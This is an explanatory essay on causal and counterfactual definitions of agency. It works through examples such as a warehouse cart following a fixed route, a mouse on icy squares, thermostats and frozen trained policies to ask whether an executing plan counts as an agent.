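# Is an executing plan an agent? Causal and counterfactual definitions of agency applied to fixed machine-generated plans

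## Fixed plans, interventions and the question of who acts

Planning, in artificial intelligence and robotics, is the search for a course of action that leads from a starting state to a goal. The simplest plan is a list of actions. For example, a program might receive a map of a warehouse, the position of a cart, and the number of the shelf where the cart should leave a box. The program compares routes and writes down the shortest one: forward six metres, left turn, forward four metres, lower the box. An operator then switches the program off, and the cart's motor controller carries out the four steps. The cart has no camera or bumper switch, so if someone has parked a pallet in the aisle since the plan was made, the cart runs into it, makes its left turn anyway, and lowers the box in the wrong place.

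During the search, the program selected moves based on where the box would end up. During the drive, the box still heads for the shelf, and the order of the moves makes sense only in light of the shelf, but no running part of the system would behave differently if the shelf were gone. One could say that the cart is acting for a goal at that point, or the program that no longer runs, or the two together, or nothing. Definitions of agency disagree about this case mainly because they differ on which changes in the world a system must respond to, and when.

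The question comes up for AI because some proposals for safer systems favour programs that output plans for others to carry out, rather than programs that act themselves. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies AI systems using causal models, want to clarify what agency is partly to help design non-agentic systems, such as artificial scientists and question-answering "oracles".

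### Terms

Mr Jones, a gardener in that group's examples, can illustrate the terms. On Sunday he works out when his lawn will need water and sets a sprinkler timer for the week. He is the *planner*, the system that searches for a plan and writes it down. His schedule (on at six, off at half past, every day) is a *fixed plan*, a sequence of actions settled before execution and carried out without revision. The timer is the *executor*, meaning whatever carries out the plan's steps as written. "Water whenever it isn't raining" is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every observation. In *closed-loop control*, later actions depend on observations made during execution, as when a sprinkler with a soil probe shuts off once the soil is wet.

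Engineers call a fixed plan *open-loop*, which LaValle explains in the textbook *Planning Algorithms* as meaning that no information is fed back during execution. LaValle notes that a list of actions is enough when their effects are completely predictable, because the starting state and the list then determine every later state. When the effects are unpredictable, the same plan can run twice from the same starting state and end in different states. The usual remedy is to make the plan a function of the state. If $X$ is the set of states, $U$ the set of actions and $1,\dots,K$ the stages, LaValle defines a stage-dependent plan as a function $\pi: X \times \{1,\dots,K\} \to U$, which returns an action $u = \pi(x,k)$ for state $x$ at stage $k$. A fixed plan is the special case in which the action depends only on $k$.

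A fixed plan is technically a policy that returns the same action at stage $k$ regardless of the sensor readings. A definition of agency that required only a policy therefore could not distinguish the timer from the gardener.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* can be used to work out what a system would have done if things had been different. It consists of variables and a rule for each variable that determines its value from the values of its causes. In an example from *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, it rains with probability 0.3, the sprinkler is on exactly when it is not raining, and the grass is green exactly when it rains or the sprinkler is on. Rain is *exogenous*, meaning its value comes from outside the model. The sprinkler and the grass are *endogenous*, and their rules are deterministic.

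An *intervention* changes one variable or rule from outside and leaves the other rules as they were. Forcing the sprinkler off, written do(sprinkler = off), is different from observing that it is off. The sprinkler is normally off only on rainy days, so an observer who sees it off can be certain that the grass is green. If someone disconnects the sprinkler, the constant "off" replaces its old rule, rain keeps its probability of 0.3, and the grass is green only if it rains. The probability of green grass is then 0.3 instead of 1. Statistics on how often rain, a running sprinkler and green grass occur together aren't enough to calculate this second probability, because they don't show which rule to replace. The arrows from cause to effect do, and they also show that painting the grass green doesn't affect the sprinkler.

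A *counterfactual* question also takes into account what we know about the actual case. For example, the sprinkler is on today and the grass is green, and we ask whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off. Because the sprinkler is on, we know it isn't raining, so the probability of rain falls from 0.3 to 0. We then set the sprinkler to off and work out the effect on the grass. With no rain and no sprinkler, the grass is not green, so the probability of green grass is 0, compared with 0.3 under the plain intervention.

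### Before the policy or after it

Nobody in that model could learn of an intervention and respond to it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds decision-makers by leaving some variables without a rule until an agent chooses one. An intervention can then come before the agents choose their policies, so that they know of it and may adapt, or after, when they can no longer change their policies. Suppose a contractor replaces Mr Jones's turf with a variety that stays green without water. If Mr Jones learns of this before he chooses a watering policy, he can leave the sprinkler off all summer. Otherwise, he waters the lawn unnecessarily.

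They give each rule its own variable. An *object-level variable* represents something that happens, such as the sprinkler being on. A *mechanism variable* represents the rule by which an object-level variable depends on its causes, such as Mr Jones's watering policy or the way his grass responds to water. Interventions made before the agents choose their policies act on mechanism variables and can affect that choice. Interventions made afterwards act on object-level variables and do not affect it.

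Hammond and colleagues' hiring game shows how much the timing can matter. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated system, which has data on the worker's degree but not their temperament, decides whether to offer a job. Getting the job raises the worker's payoff by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard-working person and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. Suppose a lottery now sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament.

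If the firm knows about the lottery before it sets its hiring rule, it learns nothing from a degree, and hiring everyone (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5) beats hiring no one (−0.5). The worker's expected payoff is then 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. If the firm has already settled on hiring only graduates, which is one of the equilibrium rules of the original game, and the lottery comes as a surprise, a worker who wins a place gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 on average and a worker who loses gets nothing, so the expected payoff drops to 1.75. The payoffs differ because the first calculation introduces the lottery before solving the game, while the second introduces it afterwards and keeps the firm's rule fixed.

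Hammond and colleagues add that the difference lies in the information agents have when they decide, not in the order of events. For plans, an *intervention before planning* is a change to the world that the planner learns of before it writes the plan, and an *intervention after planning* is a change made once the plan is fixed. If someone tells the warehouse program at nine that a pallet will arrive at noon, the pallet's arrival is an intervention before planning, even though the cart doesn't meet the pallet until noon. If a pallet has stood in the aisle for a month but is missing from the map, the program writes the same plan as it would if the pallet had arrived after planning.

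A fixed policy is different from a fixed plan. An intervention made after the policy is set cannot change the policy, but it can still change the actions. If Mr Jones has settled on "water whenever it isn't raining" and it rains unexpectedly, the sprinkler stays off and his policy is unchanged, whereas his timer would water in the rain. A cart with a bumper switch and the rule "if blocked, back up and try the next aisle" would get round the pallet without replanning, while the cart with the list would do so only if somebody reported the pallet in time. Everyone agrees on what responds to what in these cases, and when, but not on which of these facts agency depends on.

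### Dennett's intentional stance

One long-standing answer is based on prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can take the *physical stance* and use its physical state and the laws of nature. One can take the *design stance* and assume that it works as designed, which is how almost anybody can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. Or one can take the *intentional stance*, which Dennett (1981) describes in *True Believers*. In this stance, one decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

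Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, uses the example of a chess computer. He observed that the best machines of the day had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move and expect the machine to make it. At this stage he claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the machine works, and he called the decision to do so pragmatic. Ten years later he went further, claiming that any system is a believer in the fullest sense of the word if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour.

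An observer who takes the intentional stance toward the cart, knowing only that it delivers boxes to shelves, will predict an ordinary drive fairly well by asking what a sensible deliverer would do. When the pallet appears, the observer expects a detour, but the cart drives into the pallet. Predictions from the intentional stance always depend on what information the observer attributes to the system, so the observer can account for the collision by attributing to the cart the belief that the aisle is clear. However, no number of collisions will correct that belief. Dennett holds that any false belief needs a special history to explain it, such as a hallucination or a fraud. Here, that history involves only the program that read the map.

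Anyone who has the list can predict every command to the motors from the design stance, with or without the pallet, and without mentioning shelves. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a relevant "unity condition", using the example of an animal that seeks food in many different ways in response to different sensory inputs. Those behaviours probably share no physiological feature that other behaviours lack, but the description "it is after food" unites them. The cart's behaviour already has a simple mechanical unity, because the cart always executes the next line. The searching program is a better candidate, at least if it finds good routes through many warehouses for many different shelves, because the goal then unites lists that have few lines in common.

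### Four conditions for agency

A second tradition, closer to biology, looks at how a system is organised. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be the active source of its interaction with them, and regulate that interaction by a norm of its own that it can fail to meet. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, split the last condition in two, which gives the four-part version: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions in light of that goal.

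The original paper applies its conditions to particular interactions as well as to whole creatures. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and is the source of the movement, but no norm governs the movement, so it is not an action. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but the mother is the source of the warmth. A bacterium that swims towards nutrients, and so keeps its own metabolism going, meets every condition.

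Taken strictly, this account is of little help with the warehouse, because the program and the cart both fail to qualify as agents. Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to produce its own boundary and norms, as a cell produces its membrane. They observe that a robot usually owes its unity to its mechanical structure or to criteria that its designer finds useful, though they leave room for agents that are not alive. Abel and colleagues read the account more loosely and let an observer draw the boundary, and the remaining conditions then start to distinguish the program from the cart.

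The condition that an agent be the source of its action is the hardest to apply. Barandiaran and colleagues compare someone diving into the sea with someone falling off a cliff. Gravity produces much the same motion in both cases, but they argue that the dive is still an action because the diver's muscles changed the terms of the interaction at take-off, and the condition requires such control only at certain times. A fixed plan is similar in that all the control comes at the start, which is a reason to count the drive as something the *planner* does. The similarity is limited, though, because the diver still exists on the way down and could tuck in an arm, whereas the operator has already switched the planner off.

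Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as its input. Abel and colleagues argue that all four conditions are relative to a frame, a set of choices about where the system's boundary lies, which variables count as causes, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. If the boundary encloses only the cart, its only input is the list, and it does respond to that, since a different list produces a different drive. If the boundary encloses both the program and the cart, the whole system adapts to any pallet reported before planning, but not to one that appears later. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its causal definition on this kind of response, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

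## A mouse that fixes its route in advance: the causal-graph test

Kenton and colleagues want a definition that separates things that act for a reason from things that merely happen to suit a purpose. One of their examples is a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe and reduce the flow, but would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock's size and the firm's price are both optimal, so observing them is not enough to tell the two cases apart. The definition therefore depends on what the output would have been if its consequences had been different.

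When the aisle is clear, the warehouse cart's list of moves is as well suited to its purpose as the rock is. Whether the cart is also as unresponsive as the rock depends on what counts as its policy. The paper's causal graphs make that question precise enough for calculation.

### The mouse and its odds

The smallest example in the paper is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 otherwise.

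There are three object-level variables: the choice $D$, the position $X$ and the utility $U$. The choice affects the position and the position affects the utility, so the graph is $D \to X \to U$. A mouse that chooses right can find the cheese in two ways, by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there instead:

$$\Pr(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

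Choosing left gives 0.30. In general, the advantage of right over left is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, which here is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. So right is better when $p$ and $q$ are on the same side of one half, and left is better when they are on opposite sides. If either equals one half, the two choices are equally good.

Each object-level variable also has a mechanism variable, written with a tilde. $\widetilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\widetilde{X}$ is the slipperiness $p$, and $\widetilde{U}$ is the rule for the cheese, $q$. If someone changes $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse knows, it switches from right to left. The graph therefore has an arrow from $\widetilde{U}$ to $\widetilde{D}$, opposite in direction to the chain from the choice to the cheese.

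The mouse might learn of the change through repetition. Kenton and colleagues imagine an experimenter who repeatedly puts the mouse on the ice and a mouse that can revise its rule only between episodes. An intervention on a mechanism changes the odds in every episode, so the mouse can adapt, but an intervention on an object-level variable changes something in a single episode after the mouse has settled on a rule, when it can no longer adapt.

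### Finding the arrows and labelling them

The first algorithm in the paper discovers the graph by experiment. To test whether one variable directly affects another, the experimenter holds all the remaining variables fixed, changes the first, and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. The experimenter repeats this for every ordered pair, including pairs with mechanism variables. The mouse's six variables make thirty pairs, two of which yield arrows into the decision rule. One is the arrow from the cheese's rule. The other comes from the ice, because if $q$ stays at 0.9 and $p$ falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the advantage of right changes from 0.4 to −0.4, and the mouse does best to choose left and slide right.

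The mouse adapts to both, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues express this by labelling some of the arrows between mechanism variables as *terminal edges*, meaning that the rule at the arrow's head responds to a variable for that variable's own sake. An arrow from $\widetilde{W}$ to $\widetilde{V}$ has to pass two tests:

- **Cut $W$ off from its effects.** $\widetilde{V}$ must still respond to $\widetilde{W}$ when $W$ no longer influences anything further along. Otherwise $W$ matters only as a means.
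- **Cut $V$ off from its effects.** $\widetilde{V}$ must stop responding to $\widetilde{W}$ when $V$ no longer influences anything. Otherwise the response has nothing to do with what $V$ brings about.

The experimenter cuts a variable off by changing the mechanisms of its direct effects so that they no longer depend on it. The change has to be made to the mechanisms so that an agent, if there is one, knows about the cut.

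The first test of the arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by giving the mouse cheese equally often in either square. The mouse then has no reason to care how slippery the floor is, so it stops adapting to $p$, and the arrow isn't terminal. The arrow from the cheese's rule passes the first test trivially, because $U$ has no effects in the graph to cut. For the second test, the experimenter makes the floor so slick that the mouse ends up in the right-hand square half the time whatever it chooses. The mouse gains nothing by switching, so it stops responding to $q$, and the arrow is terminal.

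The second algorithm uses these arrows to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge points into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, the choice is a decision, the cheese is a utility and the position is a chance variable. A third algorithm works in reverse and draws the mechanism arrows that a given game should have.

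### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct labels under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from every other agent's, with at least one decision and one utility in it.
2. Agents choose optimally in every situation, whatever the interventions on mechanisms, which implies that the news of an intervention reaches them in a form they can act on.
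3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so that they never switch between equally good rules without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The proof is constructive. If $D$ is a decision, a chain leads from it to a utility. The experimenter sets every link to pass its input along unchanged, so that the utility is 1 when the decision is 1, and the agent chooses 1. When the experimenter then inverts the last link, the agent switches to 0, which reveals the arrow. If the experimenter cuts the decision off from the chain, every rule has the same payoff, and the agent doesn't switch because it breaks ties in a fixed order.

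Some familiar situations break the assumptions. When a human and a robot share a single utility, for example, the first assumption fails and the second algorithm assigns all of their decisions to one agent. The fourth assumption matters more to what the theorem proves. It rules out cases where the mechanism of something that isn't a decision has an incoming terminal edge, which the algorithm would wrongly label a decision. The theorem starts from a system that is already a game with agents in it and shows that the experiments recover that description, but it does not show that everything that passes the tests is an agent.

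Ryan Carey, whom the paper thanks for comments, raised a related objection under Kenton and colleagues' forum post announcing it. He wrote that the definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. But with a physical system, one first has to decide what counts as a policy, and whether anything that influences it counts as a representation of the action's effects. Carey doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to identify them. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the formalism relies on dividing the variables this way.

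For a planner and an executor, the division is fairly easy to make, since one can inspect the plan in between.

### A written plan and an executed move

Suppose the mouse writes "left" or "right" on a slip of paper before it steps onto the ice, and its legs then follow what is written. The part of the mouse that chooses is the planner, and the legs are the executor. Kenton and colleagues do not split the mouse's choice this way. The graph and calculations that follow apply their method but are not from their paper.

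The choice $D$ becomes two variables, the plan $P$ and the executed move $M$, so the chain is now $P \to M \to X \to U$. The rule for the move, $\widetilde{M}$, is "copy the plan". To see what the planner responds to, let the legs copy the plan with probability $c$ and do the opposite otherwise. The advantage of writing "right" over writing "left" is then

$$(2c-1)(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

With reliable legs, $c = 1$ and the advantage is 0.4, as before. Moving any one of the three numbers across 0.5 reverses the best plan, so arrows run into $\widetilde{P}$ from all three mechanisms. For example, if someone rewires the legs to do the opposite of what is on the slip and the planner knows it, the planner writes "left", the legs go right, and the mouse still finds the cheese with probability 0.70. The planner treats the legs the same way it treats the ice, as something that lies between the plan and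 the cheese.

Only the arrow from the cheese's rule is terminal. The arrow from $\widetilde{M}$ fails the first test because the planner stops responding to what the legs do if the mouse's position no longer depends on its move. The arrow from $\widetilde{X}$ fails it for the same reason as in the original graph. The arrow from the cheese's rule passes it because $U$ still has no effects. It also passes the second test, because if the legs always go right regardless of the slip, a different plan would gain nothing and the planner stops responding to $q$. The plan is therefore a decision and the cheese is its utility.

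No arrows run into $\widetilde{M}$, the rule for the move. If the odds change to $q = 0.1$ before planning, the planner writes "left" and the legs go left. The move has changed, but the rule is still "copy the plan", and no change to the ice, the cheese or the planner alters it. The executed move therefore counts as a chance variable, like the position on the ice.

One might reply that the legs do have a goal, which is to match the plan. The paper includes a similar system, based on a common reinforcement learning design called *actor-critic*. A critic estimates the reward that each available action would bring, and an actor picks an action according to those estimates. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action it picks. Kenton and colleagues find a terminal edge from this utility's mechanism to the actor's rule, so the actor is an agent in its own right, even though its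 only goal is a high estimate from the critic. If someone changed its utility to favor low estimates, it would start choosing the actions that the critic rates lowest.

We can run the same experiment on the legs. We add a variable that is 1 when the move matches the plan and 0 when it doesn't, then reverse it so that a mismatch counts as success. An executor that was trying to succeed would start making moves that differ from those on the slip, but the legs keep copying the slip.

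*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a newer definition of an agent, which shows why it is so easy to attribute a goal to the legs. A mechanism variable is an agent, relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, if it responds rationally to that utility whatever the other mechanisms are. By this definition everything is an agent if the utility function is constant, because any behaviour maximises a constant. The legs also qualify under a utility function that isn't constant, "1 if the move matches the plan, otherwise 0", because copying the plan always maximises it. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore add the term *non-trivial* agent, for an agent whose rule differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The legs have the same rule in every setting, which makes them what the paper calls an *independent mechanism*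 and not a non-trivial agent.

A longer plan doesn't change this. Suppose a plan has a hundred moves, each with its own copying rule, and someone describes them together as "the drive". Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a coarser description that meets three conditions cannot turn a group of independent mechanisms into a non-trivial agent. It must predict the same results as the detailed description under matching interventions, each of its interventions must correspond to one in the detailed description, and it must keep all the information about the group's inputs. Here the input is the plan, so if the coarser description keeps the full plan, the drive fails the test for the same reason as a single step.

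### Sensing is neither necessary nor sufficient

The mouse in the original example passes the test even though it moves as blindly as the legs do. No arrow from an observation leads into its choice, so its policy within an episode is just "right" or "left", a fixed plan one step long. It passes because it would have settled on the other direction if the odds had been different and it had known about them. The test doesn't require sensing while moving, so blindness doesn't explain why the legs fail.

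Giving the legs a sensor doesn't make them pass, either. Suppose they always go towards the smell of cheese instead of following the plan. This works better, because only slipping can stop the mouse, so it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 at any odds. But "go towards the smell" is as fixed a rule as "copy the plan". Even if someone moved the real food to the square without the smell in every episode, the legs would still go towards the smell. Their rule has no incoming arrows, so the algorithm labels their movement a chance variable even though they now use closed-loop control.

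A mouse that can smell the cheese before it decides, and goes towards the smell because this gives the best payoff, moves just as the hard-wired legs do at $q = 0.9$ and at $q = 0.1$. Its rule doesn't respond to the odds, since going towards the smell is best at any value of $q$. The graphical criterion that Kenton and colleagues use gives the same answer, because once the mouse can observe where the cheese is, the odds behind its placement give no further information about the payoff. The two systems behave differently only when someone changes what the smell leads to. If the food is always in the square without the smell, the choosing mouse learns to go there.

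Under this definition, then, agency depends on whether the rule would have been different, so a fixed plan can qualify and a responsive movement can fail to.

### Reversing the odds after planning

So far, every change has come early enough for the planner to take it into account. Now let the planner write "right" at the original odds, and let someone reverse the odds before the mouse steps onto the ice. The legs still go right, and the probability of finding the cheese is

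$$0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.30.$$

If the planner gets to write a fresh plan, it writes "left" and the probability goes back up to 0.70. There are four combinations:

| Odds of cheese on the right when the mouse plans | Odds when the mouse moves | Plan | Probability of finding the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | right | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | right | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | left | 0.70 |
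| 0.1 | 0.9 | left | 0.30 |

The graph has only one variable, $\widetilde{U}$, for both of the first two columns. An arrow from $\widetilde{U}$ to $\widetilde{P}$ shows that the plan responds to the cheese's rule, but it doesn't show how early the rule must change for the plan to respond.

The formalism keeps the distinction that Hammond and colleagues draw between interventions on mechanisms and on object-level variables, so an experimenter can reproduce the late reversal by leaving $\widetilde{U}$ alone and intervening on $U$ directly. But the experimenter then has to know when the plan became final, because the graph doesn't show it. A mouse that writes its slip on Monday and a mouse that decides on Friday, at the edge of the ice, have the same mechanisms and the same arrows. If the odds are reversed on Wednesday and both mice hear of it immediately, the first mouse misses the cheese more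 often than not, while the second is no worse off.

Causal graphs in general have this limitation. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard formal treatment defines variables and arrows without reference to time, even though time order is central to causation. This leaves it unclear whether a graph relates quantities at all times, at any time or at particular times, so the paper argues for defining variables with explicit reference to time. Work on agency has the same gap. Jørgensen and colleagues describe their models as models of equilibria, which do not naturally represent how agents learn or keep adjusting to one another. MacDermott and colleagues suggest extending the framework with interventions on mechanisms at different timescales, which could measure how fast an agent adapts.

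A small extension is enough for the mouse. Like the split between plan and move, it adds to what Kenton and colleagues do. Let $\widetilde{U}_0$ be the cheese's rule when the planner writes the plan, and $\widetilde{U}_1$ the rule when the mouse moves. $\widetilde{U}_1$ determines whether the mouse finds the cheese. The odds usually stay the same, so there is also an arrow from $\widetilde{U}_0$ to $\widetilde{U}_1$.

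Comparing rows of the table is equivalent to running the paper's experiment, which changes one variable while holding the others fixed. With $\widetilde{U}_1$ fixed at 0.9, lowering $\widetilde{U}_0$ from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the plan from "right" to "left" (top and bottom rows). With $\widetilde{U}_0$ fixed at 0.9, lowering $\widetilde{U}_1$ leaves the plan at "right" (top two rows). So the only arrow from the cheese's rule into the plan's rule comes from $\widetilde{U}_0$, the rule as it stood before planning. Neither variable has an arrow into the executor's rule.

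What the planner wants, though, is the cheese at the end of the run, and the earlier odds are useful to it only as a guide to the later ones. Suppose that the odds stay as they were with probability $r$ and reverse with probability $1-r$, and that the planner knows this. With reliable legs, the advantage of writing "right" is then

$$(2r-1)(2p-1)(2q_0-1),$$

where $q_0$ is the probability, at planning time, that the cheese is on the right. If the odds never reverse, this is the familiar 0.4. If someone tosses a fair coin after planning to decide whether to reverse them, it is 0, and the planner might as well ignore the earlier odds. At $r = 0$ a reversal is certain, and the planner should write the opposite of what the present odds recommend.

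The last case is like the one in which someone reports the pallet before it arrives. If the planner receives an announcement on Monday that the odds will reverse on Friday, it writes "left" on Monday, and in the time-indexed graph the arrow into the plan comes from the announcement.

### The merged graph

Kenton and colleagues number the time steps in several of their examples. In Appendix B, they derive a mechanised graph from a *bandit* problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward. They begin with two rounds, where the policy in round two depends on the choice and reward in round one. They then drop that choice and reward from the graph, which leaves a direct arrow from the reward mechanism of round one to the policy of round two. At this stage, their graph has the same form as the time-indexed mouse, because the later rule responds to the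 mechanism as it was earlier.

Kenton and colleagues then merge the two policies into one variable and the two reward mechanisms into another. Observing a merged variable means observing its value in round two, but intervening on it means setting it in both rounds. For the mouse, this would allow only interventions that change the odds at planning and execution together, which are the first and third rows of the table. In both rows, the mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.70. The two rows with 0.30 would have no counterpart in the merged graph, so the plan would appear to adapt to every change in the odds.

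There are two good reasons to merge. The definition of a mechanised model requires one mechanism per object-level variable, and not merging would leave an extra one. Without the merge, the arrow into the plan would also start from odds that no longer determine anything the mouse can eat, so the algorithm would have no basis for labelling the cheese at the end of the run a utility. The merge avoids this by linking the cheese the planner learned about to the cheese it is trying to get.

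Everitt also used Appendix B to answer Carey, who had observed that an action cannot influence itself by looping back through its own policy, so the policy can respond only to some earlier representation of the action's influence. Everitt replied that the paper should have made the appendix much more prominent because it shows how a natural division between mechanisms and object-level variables emerges from a repeated game. This is a fair answer for a bandit algorithm. If the odds change after the algorithm has settled on a policy, it does badly for a few rounds and then catches up, so treating the old and new odds as one variable ignores only the delay. A plan that runs once has no later round in which to catch up, so the delay can't be ignored.

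Putting the interventions in order can preserve the difference without assigning a time to every mechanism. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, let each agent see some of the interventions on a game and not others. They prove that the interventions can always be ordered so that each agent, when it chooses its policy, sees the game as it stands after some initial part of the sequence. An agent can adapt its policy only to the interventions it sees. Earlier work allowed only the cases where all agents see every intervention or all agents see none.

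The bottom row of the mouse's table is such a sequence. Someone reverses the odds, the mouse writes its plan, and the person restores the odds. Mishra and colleagues use the same device on a prisoner called Alice. They change the payoffs so that she and the other prisoner, Bob, would both go free if neither betrayed the other, let her choose her policy, and then change the payoffs back before Bob chooses his. A sequence is enough to recover all four rows of the table, but it contains no durations, so we cannot tell from it whether the planner had a minute or a month to revise the slip.

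### Leaving the plan out of the graph

The executed move is a chance variable in a graph that includes the plan. Kenton and colleagues stress that such labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the graph omits a decision but includes the variables it directly affects, the algorithm labels those variables as decisions instead.

If we remove the slip of paper from the graph, $\widetilde{M}$ can no longer be the rule "copy the plan", because there is no plan to copy. It instead describes which way the mouse goes overall, which responds to the cheese's odds as long as they change before planning. The algorithm now finds a terminal edge from the cheese's rule to the rule for the move and labels the move a decision. The result is the original graph of the mouse, in which a single choice replaces the plan and its execution.

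To check whether a simplification of this kind is legitimate, Jørgensen and colleagues test whether the simpler model predicts the same results as the detailed one for every intervention the modeller has matched between them. They apply this test to the actor-critic system, where the actor pursues the critic's approval and the critic pursues accurate estimates, so neither is maximising the reward. They prove that it is valid to simplify the model by dropping the critic, which leaves a single agent that does maximise the reward.

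We can treat the mouse in the same way. Whenever the planner knows about a change to the ice or the cheese, the model with the slip and the model without it predict the same moves, so we can describe the planner and legs together as one agent that goes after cheese. The two models predict different moves when the news comes too late to affect the plan. After a late reversal of the odds, someone who knows only the simpler model and assumes that the mouse decides as it moves will expect it to go left and find the cheese 70 per cent of the time, but it will go right and find the cheese 30 per cent of the time.

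## A thermostat, a blueprint and a trained network: what counts as the system

Leaving one slip of paper out of the graph turned the mouse's move from a chance variable into a decision. The choice of what to include matters in the same way for machines used long after they were designed or trained. Kenton and colleagues discuss two of these, the thermostat and the trained network, before introducing any formalism.

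### Thermostats and trained policies

Suppose someone replaces the heater in a room with a unit that cools it. The existing thermostat won't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling unit, they would probably have designed a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent under their definition.

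Suppose the thermostat switches the unit on whenever the room is below 20 °C and off otherwise, and the unit changes the temperature by one degree every ten minutes. A heater takes a room from 17 °C to 20 °C in half an hour, and the thermostat switches it off. A cooling unit takes the same room to 14 °C in half an hour and keeps running because the room is still below 20 °C. This is still closed-loop control, since the thermostat measures the room and responds to it, but nothing in the thermostat detects that switching the unit on now cools the room. A designer who knew the unit was a cooler would have had the thermostat switch it on above 20 °C, which brings a room at 23 °C down to 20 °C and leaves a room at 17 °C alone.

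Humans are the clearest agents on this account because it is easy to tell them that their actions have different consequences, and they usually adapt once they know. A thermostat has no input through which it could receive this information.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, strengthening the choices that bring reward. Developers often freeze the result, so the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, no longer change. Kenton and colleagues treat a frozen policy like the thermostat. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy. They admit that having to consider a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they think it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process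 that creates them.

Three of the same researchers were later less strict about thermostats. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, and ranks a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. A thermostat that scores nothing for adaptation can still score for its influence on the room or for the information it takes in. A cart working through a list would also score for influence, but it takes in no information about the warehouse.

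### Fixed lists and frozen policies, with and without their makers

In the three-square world, we can compare a fixed plan directly with a frozen policy. One mechanical mouse carries a list with a single line, "right". Another has a nose and a trained rule, "go towards the smell of cheese". At the original settings, the ice takes a mouse where it was heading with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse with the list finds the cheese with probability 0.70, and the mouse with the nose finds it with probability 0.75.

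Now someone treats the ice so that it sends a mouse the wrong way three times out of four, which makes $p = 0.25$. The list succeeds with probability

$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30,$$

and the nose with probability 0.25. If the makers hear about the ice first, the planner writes "left", the trainer produces the rule "go away from the smell", and the old success rates return.

| | Maker left out | Maker included |
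|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Stays "right", succeeds with probability 0.30: not an agent | Becomes "left", succeeds with probability 0.70: agent |
| Closed-loop policy | Stays "towards the smell", succeeds with probability 0.25: not an agent | Becomes "away from the smell", succeeds with probability 0.75: agent |

Both makers would also respond to a change in the rule for where the cheese is placed, as the label requires. The planner would change the list if the odds reversed, and the trainer would change the policy if the cheese were always in the square without the smell.

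The verdicts differ between the columns but not between the rows. The nose has an advantage over the list, because on the original ice it finds the cheese equally often whatever the odds. An engineer would value that advantage, but the causal test doesn't detect it.

This test alone does not separate systems that act from plans that something else carries out. Anyone who uses it to argue that a cart carrying out a list is not an agent must say the same of a frozen network that steers the cart by camera, even if the network dodges a hundred pallets in an afternoon. It would be inconsistent to include the network's training but leave out the list's planning, since both the training process and the planner would have produced something else in a different world.

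### The thermometer and its blueprint

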